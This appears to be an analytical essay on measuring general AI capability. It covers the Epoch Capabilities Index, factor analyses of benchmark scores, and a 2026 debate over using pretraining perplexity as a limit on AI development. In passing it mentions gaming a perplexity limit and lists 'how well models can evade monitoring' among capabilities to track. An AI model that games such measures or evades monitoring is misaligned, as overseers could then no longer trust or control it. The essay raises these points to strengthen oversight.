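- Model Q scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2. It also scores 27 percent on the hard one, which must therefore have a difficulty of 3.
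- Model R scores 50 percent on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 3.

R is three units above P, and Q is the only link between them. In practice the slopes are also unknown, so the method needs many overlapping results. Ho and colleagues fitted all the parameters together by least squares, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

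The data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense reasoning benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

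Epoch AI's explanations of what the ECI means are not fully consistent. On one page, Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test and says it is meant to capture "a broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks". On another, it calls the ECI a composite metric. Epoch AI also describes the single-number assumption as over-simplified, and Ho and colleagues say it is false. They adopted it because it was the simplest option and they wanted to see whether it would give informative results.

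The equation accounted for an average of 71 percent of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. The capability estimates also explained 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of models' time horizons, against a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks with enough data. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete at a given success rate. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A reflective model with one factor can't explain these differences, which Ho and colleagues see as weak evidence that the developers optimise for different things.

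Comparing distances on the ECI scale also assumes that equal differences in score stand for equal differences in capability. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) rely on such distances in *Frontier Lag*. They found that the median academic paper evaluating language models tested models 10.45 ECI points below the best one then available, which they describe as about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

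*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that these distances come from the logistic curve, which Epoch chose by convention. Other curves can fit the data equally well and would space the models differently, though the essay acknowledges that this wouldn't change the broad picture much. Its more serious objection is that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so an apparent acceleration might come from a change in the tests. The equation can distinguish this from a real acceleration only by assuming that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching, which seems unlikely to hold exactly.

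*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how fast AI prices have fallen after adjusting for improving quality, which requires a single number for quality. Zhu fitted a similar equation to 4,605 scores from 782 models, but used it explicitly as an "aggregator of characteristics", much as older price indexes for computers combined clock speed and memory. Used this way, the latent variable is a convenient summary, and nobody has to believe that it causes the scores.

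Zhu then removed six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, which happens when test questions leak into training data. The models' rankings barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.998). But under two of the three methods for handling measurement error, the estimated annual fall in the logarithm of price shrank by 0.40 and 0.51. For comparison, Zhu's main estimate of that fall was 0.51, or about 40 percent a year. Calling the scale an aggregator avoids the claim about causes, but the price estimate still depends on how far apart the models are on the scale.

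### When an extra benchmark changes the ranking

Two invented models show what is at stake in a simple average:

| | Maths | Science | Coding | Mean of three | Second coding test | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 50 | 73.3 | 50 | 67.5 |
| Model B | 75 | 75 | 65 | 71.7 | 65 | 70.0 |

A leads until someone adds a second coding test, and then B leads. Neither model has changed.

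On a formative reading, the two averages measure different things, because coding makes up a third of the first and half of the second. If maths and science share the remaining weight equally, B leads whenever coding counts for more than 40 percent. How much coding should count depends on what the score is for. Fixed category weights would prevent coding's weight from changing by accident. If the two coding tests were averaged first and coding stayed at a third, A would still lead by 73.3 to 71.7.

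On a reflective reading, one of the models has more general capability, and both averages are imperfect evidence of which one. A lead of 1.7 points on three tests is weak evidence, so a reversal is not very surprising. The fourth test doesn't settle the question either, because B beat A by 15 points on both coding tests, which suggests that the tests share something specific to coding. If so, their errors are correlated, and the second test adds much less information about general capability than a test in a new area would. A researcher could add a separate coding factor to the measurement model, or give the pair less weight.

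Using the ECI equation wouldn't remove the problem. If all four benchmarks had the same slope and difficulty, the least-squares estimate of capability would depend only on the plain mean, so the ranking would reverse in the same way. If the benchmarks differed in slope or difficulty, their weights would differ too, but two similar coding tests would still be counted as independent evidence. The reflective equation gives a reason to regard the reversal as an error, but correcting it requires further assumptions about which tests overlap.

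### Perplexity as a limit on capability

The choice of measure became a policy question in November 2026, when Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using a single indicator to limit AI development. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that most other methods only "harness" that intelligence. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts, and lower values are better. If a model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next a probability of 0.4, its perplexity is 1/0.4, or 2.5. The natural logarithm of perplexity, here about 0.92, is the pretraining loss.

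Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the data cover 13 models, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the models had not trained on. Loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025, the paper notes. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

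Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which the Japanese news summary *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists. Loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Developers can change the measured loss through the way they train or the format of the evaluation. A limit would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

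The same summary reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

| | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3.

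The capability score comes from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks and isn't comparable with the public scores, as the reference page *Epoch AI* explains. Someone who regards the score as only an index can't conclude from the table that o3 has more of a trait called general capability, but Kaplan's objection doesn't depend on that conclusion. If models with the same loss differ this much on hundreds of benchmarks, a limit on loss would allow large changes in what models can do.

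The comparison also resembles VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test. If loss and benchmark scores were both indicators of one capability, reinforcement learning should change them in proportion to their loadings. Instead, it changes benchmark scores a great deal without changing the loss, though this is partly by definition, since developers measure loss before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki could reply that loss measures what a model learned in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning only brings it out. That may be right, but regulators and users deal with the finished model.

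Other objections concern the indicator itself. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes a naive comparison misleading. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that lower perplexity doesn't always identify the more accurate model. For example, a model that gives the right token a probability of 0.45 and a wrong one 0.5 in each of three predictions is never right, and its average loss is 0.80. A model that gives the right token 0.9 twice and 0.05 once is right two times out of three, but its average loss is higher, at 1.07.

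Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure. They think it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would presumably score poorly at predicting ordinary text. They still think a limit on perplexity would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development.

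A single indicator can suffice when it has little error and everything else of interest depends on the same construct in a stable way. A thermometer meets both conditions well enough that people don't average its readings with other signs of heat. Random error is probably not perplexity's main weakness, since developers can measure perplexity on a lot of text. The second condition may hold roughly while the training recipe stays the same, and Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a limit on loss gives developers a strong reason to change the training recipe.

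Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among reasoning models with public weights, ECI scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Kaplan would rather track several measures, including overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These could all be useful for setting limits even if they have no common cause.

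## What do factor analyses of benchmark scores show?

Factor analyses show that language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and that one dominant factor can account for much of this pattern. The number of further factors varies between analyses. Because nearly all the analyses compare existing models instead of changing one and measuring how its scores change, they can't show whether the dominant factor is a capability that causes the scores, or whether newer and larger models are better at many separate things.

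### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of tests for language models. (Some later papers give the number of tasks as 34, which is how many the HELM data contain. Burnell and colleagues dropped seven, mostly because of missing scores or because the task had no clear cognitive basis.)

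The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors accounted for about four fifths of the variance: comprehension (33 percent), language modelling, or predicting text (31 percent), and reasoning (17 percent). Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

The three-factor model fitted the data badly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.26, and researchers usually want 0.10 or less. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with so few language models. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, also gave three factors, but 29 language models are still very few for sorting 27 tasks into factors.

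Andrew Conway, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote process overlap theory, which explains human g without a general ability. The paper draws on that theory to suggest that abilities correlate because complex tasks need several of them at once. So this early study did not attribute the correlations to a single general capability.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates until 591 were left. All correlations among their 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50 percent that a general factor usually accounts for in people.

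The high figure is less impressive than it looks because nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU and none was spatial. Language models also answer more consistently than people, who get tired, and less random error means higher correlations.

The 66 percent comes from a model that Ilić and Gignac adopted after their planned one failed. They had expected a general factor above four narrower abilities, but that model gave negative error variances, which are impossible. They then tried a general factor plus one factor for knowledge and reading, and allowed the errors of three pairs of tests to correlate. This model fitted well, but they had adjusted it to the same data they used to judge its fit.

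They left open whether the factor represents intelligence or only achievement. The case for achievement comes from *Defining Intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024), which argues that current ways of training and testing AI can be expected to produce expertise rather than intelligence. A test of intelligence needs novel problems, but developers train models on enormous amounts of material similar to the tests. This dispute doesn't settle whether the factor causes test scores, because broad expertise could cause them just as well as intelligence could.

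### Larger samples and newer models

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning and language puzzles. The largest of the five factors extracted accounted for 72 percent of the common variance (the variance that the factors explain). It also correlated with model size, measured by number of parameters. Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences the factors. Instead of one dominant factor, this model had two large ones, which accounted for 41 and 36 percent of the common variance, and a third that accounted for 14 percent.

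Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusory stand-in for size, but the thesis's results don't support this well. The structured model differs from the original in two ways: it includes size, and it transforms the scores to allow for an S-shaped relation between capability and performance. With only the transformation, the factors account for 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the transformation seems to have split the dominant factor.

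Kearns also compared the structured model with observational scaling laws by hiding one subtask at a time and predicting its highest scores from the lower ones. The structured model had a lower average error (1.16 against 1.47) and did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70 percent of the advantage came from a single subtask, which involves working out from a description of a person's day when they could have done something else.

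Hardy and colleagues analysed answers to individual questions, rather than benchmark totals, from over 4,000 AI models on six benchmarks. They compared six factor structures and preferred a bifactor model, in which each question depends on a general factor and one specific to its benchmark. This model fitted the correlations better than a model with six unrelated factors (RMSEA 0.05 against 0.09), but the two predicted held-out answers about equally well. Flexible factor models also still fitted well when Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so benchmark labels are a poor guide to what questions share beyond the general factor.

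*From Benchmarks to Skills* reports eight factors. On seven of them, the top models were small (7 to 13 billion parameters) and had training that closely matched the skill. The paper used varimax rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated and would spread any general factor over the eight skills instead of showing it separately. The results are therefore not strong evidence against a general factor.

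*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses PCA to examine whether the general component changes over time. On four benchmarks, this component explained 92 percent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among those from the following six months, and 64 percent among later ones. Krakauer links the fall to the arrival of models specialised in reasoning.

The three groups contained eight, seven and four models. Four models can yield at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were unrelated. When Krakauer instead added models to the sample one by one, the first component stayed above 90 percent. The decline may be real, but four models are too few to establish it.

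*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) studied recent leading models on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. The complete data covered 96 configurations, counting a model at two reasoning settings twice. The standard rules for choosing the number of factors all gave one. Zhu then hid each professional benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 explained 77 percent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 percent.

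The improvement is small but statistically clear, and three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better. Three factors did better than the average with linear prediction methods, but worse with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall.

| Study | Sample | Method | Factors | Share of the first or general factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Exploratory factor analysis | 3 | 33% of total variance |
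| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Confirmatory factor analysis | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% of total variance |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 models, 44 benchmarks | Exploratory factor analysis | 8 | – |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 subtasks | Exploratory factor analysis | 5 | 72% of common variance |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 models, 6 benchmarks | Confirmatory factor analysis | 1 general, 6 specific | – |
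| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | PCA | 1 | 90% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Exploratory factor analysis | 1 by the rules, 3 extracted | 74.5% of common variance |

The shares aren't directly comparable. A share of common variance leaves out everything specific to a single test, so it is usually higher than a share of total variance. The share of common variance also depends on how many factors the researcher extracts. Zhu's 74.5 percent comes from the three-factor version, whereas a single factor would hold 100 percent of the common variance by definition.

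### Size and release date

Larger models tend to do better on most tests, and so do newer ones. Size or date could therefore make scores correlate even if the underlying skills had nothing else in common. Three of the studies removed one of these influences and measured what was left:

- Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between Kearns's subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48.
- Removing the trend over time lowered the first component's share in Krakauer's data from 90 to 77 percent.
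- The same kind of adjustment lowered the first factor's share in Zhu's data from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the uncertainty was large enough to include no change at all.

So neither size nor date explains the whole pattern, but both are crude measures of how developers improve their models. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data, which could also affect many skills at once.

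A good reply to this argument is that size may cause a real general capability, which then causes the scores. If so, removing the effect of size also removes part of the capability. Among children aged six to twelve, the older ones do better on almost every test, and adjusting for age lowers the correlations. That doesn't make the older children's abilities any less real. In Kearns's own model, size influences capabilities, which influence scores, and Kearns says that the analysis can't support causal conclusions.

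Hardy and colleagues' results allow a rough check of this reply, similar to VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test. If size affects scores only through general capability, it should have no effect on the benchmark-specific factors. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 units in the general factor and changes of between −0.08 and 0.13 in five of the six specific factors. The sixth, for MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), rose by 0.52. Larger models seem to know more than their general capability would predict.

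That result fits a common cause fairly well, with one clear failure. It is still weak evidence for one, because size has such a broad influence that it could improve hundreds of separate skills by similar amounts and produce much the same result.

### Models as a sample

Factor analysis normally treats the cases as independent draws from a population. For most purposes, this is close enough to true of people, but it isn't for language models. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models. If 500 entries descend from five base models, the correlations may mostly reflect how those five differ, and the effective sample is much smaller than 500.

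Removing copies doesn't necessarily weaken the general factor. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the first factor's share rose from 74.5 to 90 percent. A more serious problem is that developers shape the population of models. They train on overlapping text, build each model to beat the last, and optimise for benchmarks they know about, as Krakauer notes. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests.

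A strong general factor could reflect a business strategy that AI companies share. If every company wants an all-round assistant, their models' skills will improve together. The correlations between skills would fall if half of the companies switched to specialised coding models, even with no change in how a given model works.

### Deciding how many factors to keep

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for keeping them. Most rules use eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each component accounts for. The Kaiser rule keeps components with eigenvalues above 1, meaning those that account for more variance than a single benchmark does. Parallel analysis keeps components whose eigenvalues exceed what random data of the same size would produce. In Zhu's data, the second eigenvalue was 0.91 and the random threshold was 1.57, so neither rule keeps the second component.

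The threshold set by random data falls as the sample grows. With 4,395 models and 19 subtasks, random data would give a largest eigenvalue of about 1.1. A weak second dimension of equal strength in both studies could therefore exceed the threshold in Kearns's but not in Zhu's. Rules for choosing the number of factors can also conflict with measures of fit. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parallel analysis supported keeping one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly.

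Krakauer looked for narrower abilities by removing the first component and examining the remaining correlations among five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer reads this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but the method produces such a result almost automatically. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, and five such quantities with similar variances have an average correlation of about −0.25.

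Epoch AI found better evidence of a second dimension, which it nicknamed "Claudiness". Claude models are at one end because they are relatively good at tasks that require acting over many steps and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. This fits the pattern that Ho and colleagues found in the errors of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Measurement invariance

A difference like Claudiness is a problem for any single scale. To compare two groups on a latent variable, researchers need measurement invariance, which means that the indicators relate to the latent variable in the same way in both groups. With an intercept νᵢ (nu) added, the reflective equation is:

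xᵢ = νᵢ + λᵢ ξ + εᵢ

Invariance requires the intercept νᵢ and the loading λᵢ to be the same in every group. Suppose a vision test has a loading of 10 in two model families, but an intercept of 40 in one and 55 in the other. A model from the first family with a capability of 1.5 and a model from the second with a capability of 0 would both have an expected score of 55. Anyone who assumed invariance would wrongly conclude that they were equally capable.

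Psychologists test for invariance when they compare, say, two countries. Sühr and colleagues argue that it can't be assumed even between AI models, let alone between models and people. Two models can differ in architecture, training data and later tuning, so they may use different processes to answer the same question. A model that has seen thousands of similar questions can answer from memory, while another has to work out the answer.

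Hardy and colleagues found that models set up to follow instructions in a chat format scored 1.82 units higher than other models on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of instruction following, and 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. These models should therefore do better on IFEval and worse on MuSR than other models with the same general capability. On a scale that gives each model a single capability score, part of this difference would wrongly appear as a difference in general capability.

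### What happens when training changes

Experiments are more informative than further factor analyses, because a common cause and a set of separate skills lead to different predictions:

| | One common cause | Separate skills |
|---|---|---|
| Training targets one benchmark | If general capability rises, all scores rise in proportion to their loadings; otherwise only the target score rises | The target score rises, along with scores on tests that use the same skills |
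| Scale increases | All scores rise in proportion to their loadings | Each score rises by however much its skills benefit from scale |

A gain on only the target benchmark doesn't refute the common cause, since every reflective indicator has some variance of its own. How much the gain should raise the general capability score depends on how the score is interpreted. On a reflective reading, the score should hardly change, because the model has become better at one test without becoming more capable in general. On a formative reading, the score should rise in proportion to the benchmark's weight.

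Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) examined such gains in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Training on the test task means preparing a model for a type of question, for example by including multiple-choice exams in its training data. It doesn't require access to the test's own questions. Models released after November 2023 did better on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, than older models trained with similar compute. When the researchers gave every model the same additional training on relevant tasks, the newer models' advantage essentially disappeared.

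This suggests that the newer models had mostly been better prepared for those tests. In a factor analysis of the original scores, that preparation could easily have looked like general capability, because developers had prepared their models for several popular benchmarks at once. The experiment also suggests fixing this by preparing all models equally before comparing them. But it doesn't show whether the extra training improved performance on unrelated tests, which we would need to know to distinguish the two columns of the table.

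The data of Burnell and colleagues contain something closer to that comparison. They include three small GPT-3 models, called ada, babbage and curie, and versions of each that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions:

| Change after instruction training | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | +0.20 | −3.49 | +0.03 |
| babbage | +0.18 | −1.51 | −0.01 |
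| curie | +0.15 | −1.09 | −0.05 |

Language modelling got much worse in all three, comprehension improved slightly, and reasoning hardly changed. A single capability on which all these tasks load positively can't produce that pattern, because a change in it would move all the scores in the same direction. The example is a little unfair to the common-cause view, since instruction training moves a model away from plain text prediction by design. The factor scores also come from the factor model that fitted badly.

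A fairer experiment would train several copies of one model, each on a different narrow skill, such as coding or legal reasoning. It would then test every copy on a wide range of benchmarks and compare the gain on each benchmark with its loading on the general factor. If training on coding raised law and medicine scores in proportion to their loadings, that would be hard to explain if the benchmarks measured only separate skills.
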